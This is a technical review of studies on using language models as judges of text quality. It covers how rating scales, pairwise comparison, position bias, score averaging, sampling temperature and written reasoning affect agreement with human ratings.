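Vaugrante and Hagendorff tried four scales in their study of sentiment and toxicity. People had rated the sentences only from 1 to 7, so the researchers converted all the judges' scores to that range. The table shows the results in points on the human scale, averaged over ten models and three prompts. The bias column doesn't distinguish between judges that rated too high and judges that rated too low.

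| Judge's scale | Sentiment, average error | Toxicity, average error | Toxicity, average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

Over both tasks, the two finer scales had an average error of 0.44 points, compared with 0.55 for the two coarser ones.

Rounding can explain most of the difference between the 1–7 scale and the finer ones. The prompts asked for whole numbers on every scale except 0–1, where the examples had two decimals. The human scores are averages of ratings from 10 or 15 people and usually fall between whole numbers. A judge whose score matched the human average exactly before rounding would be off by about a quarter of a point after rounding to a whole number from 1 to 7. On the 0–100 scale, the rounding error would be equivalent to less than 0.02 points on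 the 1–7 scale.

Real judges make other errors too, so rounding adds less than a quarter of a point to their total error. If those other errors are roughly bell-shaped and independent of the rounding, rounding to whole numbers would raise the error from 0.33 to about 0.40 on sentiment and from 0.55 to about 0.60 on toxicity. The observed errors on the 1–7 scale were 0.41 and 0.61. The finer scales therefore probably only let the judges give more precise scores, without improving their underlying judgment.

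The −3 to 3 scale has a different problem. The researchers convert its scores by adding 4, so a 0 becomes a 4. This works well for sentiment, where both numbers mean "neutral". For toxicity, a judge may give a harmless sentence a 0 to mean "no toxicity", and the conversion turns it into a 4, which the human raters' instructions describe as "moderately toxic". Vaugrante and Hagendorff also suspect that the judges read zero as neutral. Longer prompts that explained the points on the scale reduced the bias.

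Changing only the rating scale moved a judge's average toxicity score by as much as 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range. The average change was 0.19 points, but only 0.07 excluding the −3 to 3 scale. For sentiment scores, the average change was 0.06 points.

### Do the two studies contradict each other?

Li and colleagues got their best results with a short scale, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff got theirs with fine ones. The only scale both studies tested was 0–100, which came close to the best result in each. The rounding advantage that Vaugrante and Hagendorff found for fine scales could not appear in Li and colleagues' study, because judges there could give scores such as 3.5 on any scale.

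The studies also differed in the human scores they compared the judges with. Vaugrante and Hagendorff kept the human scores fixed and converted the judges' scores to the same scale. Li's group had people rate again on each scale, so a change in agreement could come from the human raters or the judges. Which scale shows better agreement can also depend on the measure. On SummEval, the 0–5 scale had the higher ICC in Li's study (0.582 against 0.567), but the 0–100 scale had the slightly smaller average error (9.7% of the range against 10.0%).

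The results support using a scale with enough steps, or allowing fractions, when the scores will be compared with human averages. They also support a scale whose zero has an obvious meaning for the quality being graded, but they do not identify one best scale.

### Odd ranges and favourite numbers

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tried thirteen scales, some deliberately strange. GPT-5 mini answered questions from six benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, conversation and instruction following, then graded the same answers on every scale. They converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 100. They did not collect human ratings, so their study shows how much the choice of scale changes the scores, but not which scale agrees best with human raters.

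On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding requests to chatbots, the average score was 97.4 with a 0–5 scale and 93.3 with either a 0–10 or a 0–100 scale. It fell to 89.9 on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48 and to 88.3 on one from 0.3 to 0.7. Across all the benchmarks and the twelve other scales, 14.2% of individual scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0–5 scale. Such differences were more common for tasks that call for an opinion about quality (19.9%) than for tasks with a checkable answer (11.8%).

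One possible cause is that the judge seems to favour certain familiar numbers and doesn't fully adjust to the range in the prompt. The strangest scales show this pattern. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5 mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to only 80 points. On a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, its most common score was 4.6, which converts to 90 points. A scale from 1.3 to 2.04 caused far less trouble because the judge often chose 2.0, which is close to the maximum.

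Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent response. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, this cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2% on a set of mathematics problems. It helped much less on Arena-Hard, where the share fell from 97.1% to 71.6%. It is easier to tell when a mathematics answer deserves full marks than when a chatbot's reply does.

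Stronger judges' scores generally changed less when the rating scale changed. When the scale went from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores and 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's moved by more than 10 points, compared with 94.0% for Llama 3.1 70B and 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. The effect also depended on the language of the grading prompt. On programming tasks with the 0.74–1.48 scale, the share of GPT-5 mini's scores that moved by more than 10 points rose from 19.4% with an English prompt to 47.4% with a Korean one.

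Even ordinary scales produced different averages, not just the unusual scale from 6.2 to 7.2. If every score drops by four points, the ranking of systems stays the same, but the drop matters when someone compares averages from two studies or sets a pass mark. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5 mini gave 78.9% of the answers the top score, so it did not distinguish between those answers.

### Why compare two responses side by side?

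Asking the judge to compare two responses avoids most of these problems. It only has to decide which response is better, not whether a good one deserves a 4 or a 5. If it scores responses a point too high, the error applies to both and doesn't change which one wins. Seeing the responses together may also help it detect a difference it would otherwise miss, such as a step that only one solution includes.

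The drawback of side-by-side comparison is position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Suppose a judge considers response A better than B by 0.3 points, but whichever response comes first gets a bonus of 0.5. A then wins by 0.8 when it comes first and loses by 0.2 when it comes second. If A were better by 2 points, it would win in either position. Position bias is therefore most likely to change the verdict when the responses are close in quality, which is also when a comparison would be most useful.

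The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This removes the bias, but in the example it turns A's small lead into a tie and so loses which response the judge preferred. If the strength of each preference is available, adding the two results keeps that information, giving 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in favour of A. Both methods require twice as many judgements.

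### Comparisons of code and code summaries

Wang and colleagues also had their judges compare responses to the three programming tasks. The three responses to each of the 50 instructions make 150 pairs per task. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could choose either response or declare a tie. The researchers derived the correct verdict from the human scores and counted a difference of less than 0.5 points as a tie. About a third of the pairs were ties, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

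The best accuracy was 65.3% on translation (BatchEval), 54.7% on generation (G-Eval) and 42.0% on summarization (Prometheus 2). The summarization result is weak evidence that Prometheus 2 can judge summaries well, because it is the highest of nine methods' results and has a standard error of about 4 points, and because Prometheus 2's scores for single summaries correlated negatively with human scores.

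The researchers also report how often each judge gave the same verdict after the responses swapped places. This agreement rate was very low for the most accurate judges, and the researchers conclude that these judges compare responses inconsistently. But on translation, the accuracy and agreement figures cannot both be right.

If a judge changes its verdict on a pair, at most one of its two verdicts can be correct. If it keeps its verdict, both can be. With c unchanged pairs out of 150, the judge can have at most 2c + (150 − c) = 150 + c correct verdicts out of 300. Three judges exceed this limit:

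| Judge, translation | Unchanged pairs | Most correct verdicts possible | Correct verdicts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 20 | 170 | 172 |
| G-Eval | 26 | 176 | 194 |
| BatchEval | 32 | 182 | 196 |

The preprint and published versions of the paper by Wang and colleagues give the same figures for these judges and define agreement the same way, and neither explains the contradiction.

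One possible explanation is that the program compared the judge's answers word for word. A judge that consistently prefers response A answers "First" when A comes first and "Second" after the swap, which the program would count as a disagreement. A judge that always answers "First" would appear perfectly consistent. This would explain why Llama 2 13B had the highest agreement on translation (78.7%) even though its accuracy was 36.0%, close to guessing. Low agreement would then be a good sign for GPT-4o.

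This is only a guess, and G-Eval's 17.3% fits it less well. Wang's group set G-Eval's cutoff so that about a third of its verdicts would be ties, and a tie that recurred after the swap would count as agreement under either reading. The 17.3% would therefore mean that many of those ties disappeared. Until someone recalculates the figures from the original verdicts, they are not evidence that GPT-4o or the two frameworks are inconsistent.

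### Better evidence on position bias

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* gives a more credible estimate of how often the order of the responses matters. The most consistent of its three strong judges gave conflicting verdicts in the two orders on a quarter of the hard pairs but on far fewer of the easy ones. The small Qwen3 4B showed the same pattern at higher rates. This matches the example above, in which the order changes the verdict only when the responses are close.

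If a judge contradicts itself on 25% of pairs, at least 12.5% of its individual verdicts must be wrong, because one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs is wrong. The error rate can be higher, since consistent verdicts can also be wrong, as when a judge always prefers the longer response.

A judge that samples its answers may give a different verdict even when the order of the responses stays the same, so a verdict that changes after they are swapped may not be due to position. Repeating each comparison in the same order would show how much of the change is random. If the remaining changes mostly favour the response shown first, or mostly the one shown second, the judge has a position bias.

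### Do comparisons agree with people better than scores do?

Wang and colleagues advise developers to prefer individual scores to comparisons. GPT-4o's scores on translation had a correlation of 0.79 with the human scores, while its comparisons were 57.3% accurate. These are different measures, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that scoring works better. Even scores with a correlation of 0.79 would not produce very accurate comparisons when ties count as a third possible verdict.

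A rough calculation makes the two comparable. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the people and the judge both call the closest third of pairs ties. At a correlation of 0.79, subtracting one response's score from the other's would then give the right verdict in 64% of cases. Even a third person as reliable as the two human raters would reach only about 73% on translation. The next table compares such estimates with the judges' accuracy in side-by-side comparisons.

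| Judge | Translation, estimate from scores | Translation, side by side | Generation, estimate from scores | Generation, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 52% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 59% | 51% | 58% | 48% |
| G-Eval | 63% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| BatchEval | 66% | 65% | 55% | 53% |

In side-by-side comparison, the two frameworks did about as well as their scores would predict, while the plain prompts did 3 to 10 points worse than predicted. The predictions are probably a little high, because part of each correlation may come from differences between instructions, which don't help a judge choose between two responses to the same instruction. The judges with plain prompts may also have declared too few or too many ties.

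Summarization is the only task where side-by-side comparison clearly hurt a strong judge. GPT-4o's accuracy should have been about 40% based on its scores, but it was 25% in side-by-side comparison, which is worse than guessing. The large-model judges tended to overrate long summaries, and they may favor the longer one even more when they see both together.

In Shi and colleagues' study of reference answers, the eleven open judges matched the human choice about 5 percentage points more often when they compared two responses side by side than when they scored each one alone. This was true with or without a reference in the prompt. The two methods needed different prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

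Scoring responses individually is also at a disadvantage when the human raters always pick a winner, because a judge that gives both responses the same whole-number score hasn't picked one. This probably explains why the ALMA judge did so much better on response pairs when probability-weighted scores replaced whole numbers. A scale that is too coarse can therefore make individual scoring look worse than it is.

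A judge's training can outweigh all of this. The first Prometheus model was trained only to score single responses. On JudgeLM's test pairs, it matched less than half as many labels when it had to choose the better response directly as when the researchers compared the scores it gave each response.

### Comparing every system with the same opponent

Comparing 30 systems with one another in both orders takes 870 calls per question, while scoring each one separately takes 30. A common compromise is to compare every system with one fixed opponent and rank the systems by how often they win. This takes 60 calls per question, but the ranking depends on which opponent is chosen.

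Comparing systems with a much weaker or stronger opponent reveals little about them. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of contests, each system has a strength, and its odds of winning are its strength divided by the opponent's. If system A has a strength of 1.5 and system B has a strength of 1, then against an opponent with a strength of 1, A wins 60% of the time and B wins 50%. Against an opponent so weak that B wins 95% of the time, A wins 96.6%.

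The systems are equally far apart in both cases. But on 500 questions, the 10-point gap is more than three standard errors wide, so it would be hard to attribute to chance. The 1.6-point gap is only 1.3 standard errors wide, so chance could easily reverse it.

The model also assumes that preferences are consistent, so that a system which beats B will usually beat everything that B beats. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLM judges preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. With such a judge, A ranks above C if the opponent is B, since A beats B and C loses to it. If the opponent is A, C wins and B loses, so C ranks above B. Repeating the ranking with a second opponent of similar strength would show whether the order of the systems depends on the opponent.

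## Do sampling, averaging and reasoning bring the score closer to human scores?

Once the prompt and scale are set, a user can take the model's most probable score, sample several scores or average them. The user can also have the model write out its reasoning before scoring or answer at once.

How a score is calculated from the judge's probabilities matters because a judge rarely puts all its probability on one score. Suppose it gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Greedy decoding gives both a 4, which hides the difference between them. Weighting each score by its probability gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4 for the first response and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6 for the second, so the first clearly ranks higher.

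### The mean or the most probable score?

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compares the two on pairs of responses with a known preference. The researchers used all 2,985 pairs in RewardBench and the 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which the human raters were unanimous. In the pointwise test, the judge scored each response from 1 to 9, and the response with the higher score counted as its choice. A tie counted as half a correct choice. The table gives accuracy in percent for judges that answered without reasoning.

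| Judge | RewardBench, most probable score | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, most probable score | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 71.9 | 81.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 81.6 |

The full study also included judges that reasoned before judging and judges that saw both responses together. The mean beat the most probable score in 92 of the study's 120 comparisons.

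Nearly all of the pointwise gain from using the mean comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the mean picked the right response 72% of the time. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking ties accounts for 0.17 × (72 − 50), or 3.7 points, of GPT-4o's 4.0-point gain in accuracy. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. The mean is therefore most useful for comparing responses of similar quality and makes little difference when the scores are already far apart.

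When the researchers widened the scale to 99 points, GPT-4o's most probable scores still tied on 20% of pairs, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. The judge probably gave the same few scores repeatedly. Rounding the mean to a whole number on the same scale gave 86.5% accuracy, so using the mean is better even for someone who needs whole-number scores.

The probabilities also help with position bias. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B judge each pair of responses in both orders, writing a short explanation and then choosing the better response or declaring a tie. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they took the most probable verdict in each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they added the probabilities from both orders before taking the most probable verdict. Adding the probabilities keeps the strength of each preference, which is lost when the result is recorded as a tie.

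The best way to summarize a judge's score distribution depends on the purpose. If human scores followed that distribution exactly, the mean would have the smallest squared error, the median would have the smallest absolute error, and the most probable score would most often match the human score exactly. If a judge splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5, the mean is 3, which might be a score no rater would give.

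This may be why the mean sometimes gives more exact matches than the most probable level and sometimes fewer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. It used seven sets of essays, conversations and answers that people had rated on ordered levels. With Jev, the mean rounded to the nearest level matched the human level significantly more often than the most probable level did on four of the seven sets, and never significantly less often. With Decider, the rounded mean was significantly better on two sets and significantly worse on two. The comparison is imperfect because only the version that took the most probable answer offered the option "cannot assess".

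### When the provider hides the probabilities

If a provider reveals no token probabilities, a user can ask for the same score several times and average the replies, as G-Eval does.

In the two-response example, sampling one score for each response would produce a tie 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and otherwise put the first response ahead. With five samples each, the averages would tie only if all ten scores were 4s, which happens 0.6% of the time. Real cases are often closer than this one. A score that is 4 with 60% probability and 5 with 40% has a standard deviation of 0.49 points, so an average of five samples is typically off by about 0.22 points. Halving that error to about 0.11 takes four times as many samples, or 20.

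Yamauchi and colleagues sampled five replies from the judge for each response on BiGGen Bench. Averaging the five scores raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.635 under greedy decoding to 0.666, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.593 to 0.641. Taking the majority score instead gave 0.647 and 0.625, and the median did about as well as the majority. Most of GPT-4o's gain therefore came from keeping fractional scores such as 4.4, which a majority vote can't produce, while most of Llama's came from using several replies instead of one.

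### The temperature of one verdict and of an average

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable score. A score with probability p at a temperature of 1 has a probability proportional to p^(1/T) at temperature T. For the response with 60% on 4 and 40% on 5, the chance of drawing a 5 changes as follows:

| Temperature | Chance of a 5 | Average of many samples |
|---|---|---|
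| 1.0 | 40% | 4.40 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 4.12 |
| 0 | 0% | 4.00 |

A low temperature suits someone who wants a single verdict, because it makes the verdict more repeatable. A temperature near 1 is better for averaging, because samples drawn at a low temperature recover little of the distribution, and at zero they only repeat the greedy score. If the judge reasons first, the temperature also changes the reasoning, and the formula no longer gives the probabilities of the final scores. Some providers fix the temperature. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the judges that Rao and Callison-Burch used, runs only at a temperature of 1.

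*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) includes a small test that separates the two effects. A judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, but their average had a correlation of about 0.88 with the true level at every temperature. The researchers set the true levels themselves instead of asking human raters, and they used three widely spaced levels, which made the responses easy to put in order. The test shows that averaging removes the noise, but it provides little evidence about responses whose levels are closer together.

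In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), three judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored the answers of 32 models to 100 writing tasks at eleven temperatures, for a total of 105,600 judgments. When scores were averaged over the 100 tasks, the judges' rankings of the 32 models correlated with each other at about 0.99 at all temperatures. Agreement on individual texts varied more with temperature. In one comparison, the average correlation between two judges fell from 0.699 at temperature 0 to 0.518 at temperature 1.

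Random noise can explain the fall in correlation from 0.699 to 0.518. If a higher temperature only adds independent noise to each judge's scores, that noise makes up about 26% of the variance at temperature 1. Averaging five scores from each judge would cut that share to about 7% and raise the correlation to roughly 0.65. Song and colleagues had no human labels, so their figures only measure how well the judges agree with one another.

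The best evidence on agreement with people comes from Li and colleagues, who reran two of their judges at four temperatures on 150 items that twelve people had scored. On the 0–5 scale, Llama 3.3 70B's agreement with the human average (ICC) fell from 0.760 at temperature 0.1 to 0.744 at 1.0, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.810 to 0.782. Both declines are small enough to be due to chance, and neither judge had its reasoning mode switched on.

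Temperature also seems to have little effect on choices between two responses. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Qwen3 4B gave contradictory verdicts on 37.8% to 37.9% of hard pairs when the responses swapped places, at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. For Qwen3 30B, the range was 40.5% to 41.5%. These contradictions evidently come from the order of the responses and hardly at all from random sampling.

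An educational study found a larger effect. In *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2025), two people with medical expertise rated 21 German medical students' conversations with four fictional patients, scoring each conversation from 1 to 5 on eight questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored the same conversations at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7. With the standard prompt, the higher temperature raised GPT-4o-mini's average score by 0.26 points but barely changed GPT-4o's. GPT-4o-mini's average was already above the human average (3.52 compared with 3.19), so the increase moved it further from the human raters.

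Noise alone would not push a judge's average score in one direction, but raising the temperature can if the score probabilities are uneven. If a judge has a 60% chance of giving a 3 and a 40% chance of giving a 4 at a temperature of 1, its average rises from 3.12 at a temperature of 0.2 to 3.36 at 0.7. If the 40% chance were of a 2 instead, the average would fall by the same 0.24 points. This might be what happened to GPT-4o-mini, although Jung's group did not examine its probabilities.

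These results conflict less than they seem to. Jung and colleagues found that temperature shifted the average score of one small model, while the larger model in their study behaved like the judges that Li's group tested. Their evidence on agreement is much weaker than their evidence on that shift. The ICC with the human raters was below 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini and between 0.41 and 0.57 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.45 between the two human raters. With 21 students, an ICC of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.75, so the study could not reliably detect a modest effect of temperature on agreement. The study by Li's group used 150 items and twelve raters, which allows a firmer conclusion, at least for large models. A small judge that has to report scores on a human scale needs its own check, because temperature can shift its average score.

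### What written reasoning does to the distribution

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes an explanation before it gives a score, changes the distribution from which the score comes, so it may not bring the score closer to human scores.

Suppose a response contains an error that the judge notices in 40% of its attempts. An explanation that mentions the error ends in a 3, and one that misses it ends in a 5. Over many attempts, the average is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. But in any single attempt the explanation has already settled the matter before the model reaches the score, so nearly all the probability is on 3 or nearly all of it on 5. As a formula,

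P(score) = Σ P(explanation) × P(score | explanation)

where the sum runs over all the explanations the model might write. One reply shows only one term of the sum. The uncertainty hasn't disappeared, but it has moved from the score to the explanation, where a user who reads the probabilities of the score can't see it.

The measurements in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* match this account. On the 1-to-9 scale, GPT-4o's distribution on RewardBench had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points when it answered immediately and 0.3 points after a short explanation. The distribution narrowed in every setting for both models measured. The next table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench using the mean, or its equivalent for choices.

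| Judge | Scoring, with reasoning | Scoring, without | Choosing, with reasoning | Choosing, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy for every judge that scored one response at a time. Judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of the 40 comparisons that used the mean of the score distribution, including tests in which the judge saw both responses and scored each. The loss depends on whether the user takes the mean or the most probable score, which ignores most of the distribution. In pointwise scoring on RewardBench, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 points with the most probable score.

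When the judges had to name the better response, reasoning helped all three small models, especially Prometheus 2. Its accuracy on MT-Bench was 75.4% with an explanation and 33.4% without one, far below chance. Prometheus 2 was trained to write feedback first, so giving only a choice was unfamiliar, but that can't fully explain the gap because its scores for single responses improved when it skipped the feedback. The researchers suggest that comparing two texts is harder for a model than scoring one, so a small model gains more from working through the comparison than it loses from the narrower distribution that reasoning produces.

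GPT-4o did not need to write an explanation on RewardBench, though on MT-Bench it chose slightly better with one (87.3% against 85.9%). It ranked whole lists of responses less accurately when it used intermediate steps. On MT-Bench, it put 86.8% of pairs in the right order when it wrote the list directly, and 83.7% when it first compared every pair.

The study tried only one reasoning prompt for each task. It also took only one greedy explanation per judgment, so it covered just one term of the sum in the formula. Yamauchi's group came closer to the full sum by averaging five replies, each with its own reasoning. The table shows GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench.

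| Contents of the prompt | Reasoning, greedy | Reasoning, mean of five | Score only, greedy | Score only, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.635 | 0.666 | 0.636 | 0.664 |
| Criteria only | 0.614 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.641 |
| Reference answer only | 0.571 | 0.591 | 0.507 | 0.570 |
| Neither | 0.466 | 0.487 | 0.378 | 0.422 |

With the criteria in the prompt, reasoning made no difference, whether the researchers averaged or not, which suggests that averaging over several explanations avoids the damage seen with one. Without criteria, reasoning helped, and it helped most when the prompt had no reference answer either (0.487 with reasoning, 0.422 without). Writing an explanation may help the judge work out what a good answer should contain when the prompt doesn't specify it. Even so, 0.487 is far below the 0.664 that GPT-4o reached with a full prompt and no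 reasoning. Writing good criteria improves agreement with human raters much more than asking for an explanation does, and it costs less per verdict.

When the prompt included no criteria or reference, reasoning made the judge more consistent. Krippendorff's alpha among GPT-4o's five replies was 0.896 with reasoning and 0.833 without it. With the full prompt, the two alphas were practically equal.

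### Reasoning models and reasoning effort

GPT-4o and the small models in these studies wrote a short explanation because they were prompted to. Since then, developers have trained models to work through problems at length before answering, and many have a setting for how much reasoning to do.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low and medium reasoning effort in ten such models on their answer-checking task. On average, the setting changed accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and leniency by 2.3, and neither change was significant. Low effort may therefore save money without hurting accuracy on this task, but the judges were given the correct answers and did not have to solve the questions themselves. The researchers did not test high effort or no reasoning.

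Individual verdicts varied more than these averages. On the 47 ambiguous items that people had to decide, changing the reasoning effort flipped 13.5% of the verdicts, although accuracy changed by only 0.3 points. Some of these verdicts would presumably also have flipped between two runs at the same effort.

Reasoning matters much more in tests where the prompt doesn't include a correct answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the same small Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. The models chose between the two responses in each RewardBench pair, in both orders. The table shows the 4B model's accuracy in percent and the computation it used relative to a direct answer.

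| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1 |
| Three pooled answers | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 7.2–9.0 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Reference from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Reasoning switched on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.5–2.5 |

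Reasoning added 19 points both on the reasoning tasks, which are mostly mathematics and code, and on Chat Hard, where the differences between responses are subtle or misleading. It helped more than a reference answer from a much stronger model. On easy chat, reasoning added one point. On safety, the rubric added almost 8 points more than reasoning, probably because the right verdict depends on a policy that a model can't deduce from the responses, such as which requests a chatbot should refuse.

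Pooling three direct answers added less than 2 points in every column. This means the judge's errors on hard pairs were mostly systematic, so pooling couldn't remove them. Reasoning can remove errors the judge made because it didn't check its answer.

Even with reasoning, the model has to be capable of checking the answers. Turning reasoning on raised the score of the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) from 51.5% to 70.3% on the reasoning tasks, but its scores on Chat Hard and safety stayed below 50%, no better than guessing.

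Reasoning also made the 4B judge more consistent. When the order of the responses was swapped, it kept its verdict in 91.3% of cases, compared with 83.4% without reasoning. When Jayarao and colleagues had another model pad the worse response with extra text, consistency was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without. In the earlier study of GPT-4o and the small models, however, short explanations made severe position bias more common. Training may explain the difference, since Qwen3 was trained to use its reasoning, while the older models mostly just wrote down a justification.

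Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, repeated the comparison of judging with reasoning on and off, using Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2, and JudgeBench. The gains were again largest in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge, reasoning added little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the cases they examined by hand, reasoning helped when the judge had to verify intermediate steps, made no difference when the better response was obvious, and did harm when it introduced considerations irrelevant to the question.

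The two studies give different impressions of how much computation reasoning adds. In the table above, reasoning multiplied computation by at most 2.5. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens instead, and found that Qwen3 4B used 3.4 times as many with reasoning on a set of safety pairs and 11.2 times as many on a set of general instructions. The computation measured in the table apparently includes reading the prompt, since adding seven examples to the prompt raised it about eightfold. Generating text usually takes longer than reading it, so the token count is probably the better guide to waiting time.

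Because reasoning helps on some pairs and not on others, Zhang's group trained a small network to decide when to switch it on:

1. Run the judge in both modes on about 40,000 pairs with known preferences, and record whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took.
2. Turn each question and its two responses into a vector.
3. Train the network to choose a mode from the vector, so that accuracy is as high as possible while the average cost stays within a budget.
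4. During training, give extra weight to pairs on which the network's choices turn out wrong or expensive. This prepares it for a mix of questions unlike the training data.

On pairs like those in its training data, the network was at least as accurate as reasoning on every pair and used about half the compute. It can be more accurate because reasoning sometimes turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. On the three benchmarks, which it had not seen in training, it averaged 90.0% accuracy with the 8B judge and used 3.9 times as much compute as direct answers. The best existing method for choosing between modes was about one point less accurate, so a simpler version would do nearly as well.

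Most of these pairs have an objectively right answer, and the judges are small by the standards of late 2026. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests larger models against human labels. The judges followed an AI agent as it operated a computer and decided which subgoals it was working on and whether it had completed them. More reasoning effort improved most results. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.0 on identifying the subgoals (macro F1), compared with 98.4 for people. Raising the effort of a smaller model was often better and cheaper than using a larger one at low effort.

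There were two exceptions. Some models did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because a small budget cuts the reasoning off too early. GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol generally got worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible with more reasoning effort, because they increasingly overestimated what was possible.

Deciding whether an agent has saved a file is more like checking a proof than rating an essay, so the comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch is more informative about ratings of quality. It covers 5,003 judgments that people had also made, on essays, conversations, chatbot answers and chemistry answers. It compares three current LLM judges that reason before they answer (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with the two decision models, Jev and the Decider, on nine datasets, which gives 27 comparisons for each decision model. The LLM judges were significantly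 more accurate than Jev in four comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. Against the Decider, the counts were five and eight. Rerunning the LLM judges at high effort did not change the overall conclusion.

The decision models differ from the LLM judges in more than the absence of reasoning, so this comparison is not a controlled test like the ones with Qwen3. But if long reasoning were essential for agreeing with human ratings, the decision models, which write none, should have done clearly worse. Reasoning also rarely helped the LLM judges avoid the errors that Jev made most confidently. On those items, 96.0% of the judges' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

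One possible cause, according to Rao and Callison-Burch, is that the human raters followed each dataset's own instructions, while the LLM judges used rubrics that the researchers had rewritten. On most of the datasets with ordered levels, the judges gave lower scores than people did. The raters may have followed conventions that weren't in any rubric, such as how many mistakes a good essay may contain, and a judge can't discover those by reasoning longer about the essay.

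## Why does the same judge agree with people on some tasks and not on others?

A judge can understand the material and still fail, as GPT-4o did with the long Java summary from the study by Wang and colleagues. People scored the summary 2.75, and GPT-4o scored it 5. The task was to state what a method does without going into detail. A single sentence saying that the method goes through a directory and keeps only the subdirectories would have been enough. The summary instead explained every step, and GPT-4o's written reasons praised it for leaving out nothing important, down to the objects the method creates.

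GPT-4o apparently graded the text as an explanation, where more detail is usually better. Wang's group attributes this to verbosity bias, but newer studies don't find a general preference for long answers. In *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), 21 judges compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench. The highest correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers was 0.010. This is surprisingly low, since chance alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.02 with 2,391 pairs. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six judges even rated long answers lower than people did on BiGGen Bench and Chatbot Arena. So whether a judge overrates or underrates length seems to depend on the task.

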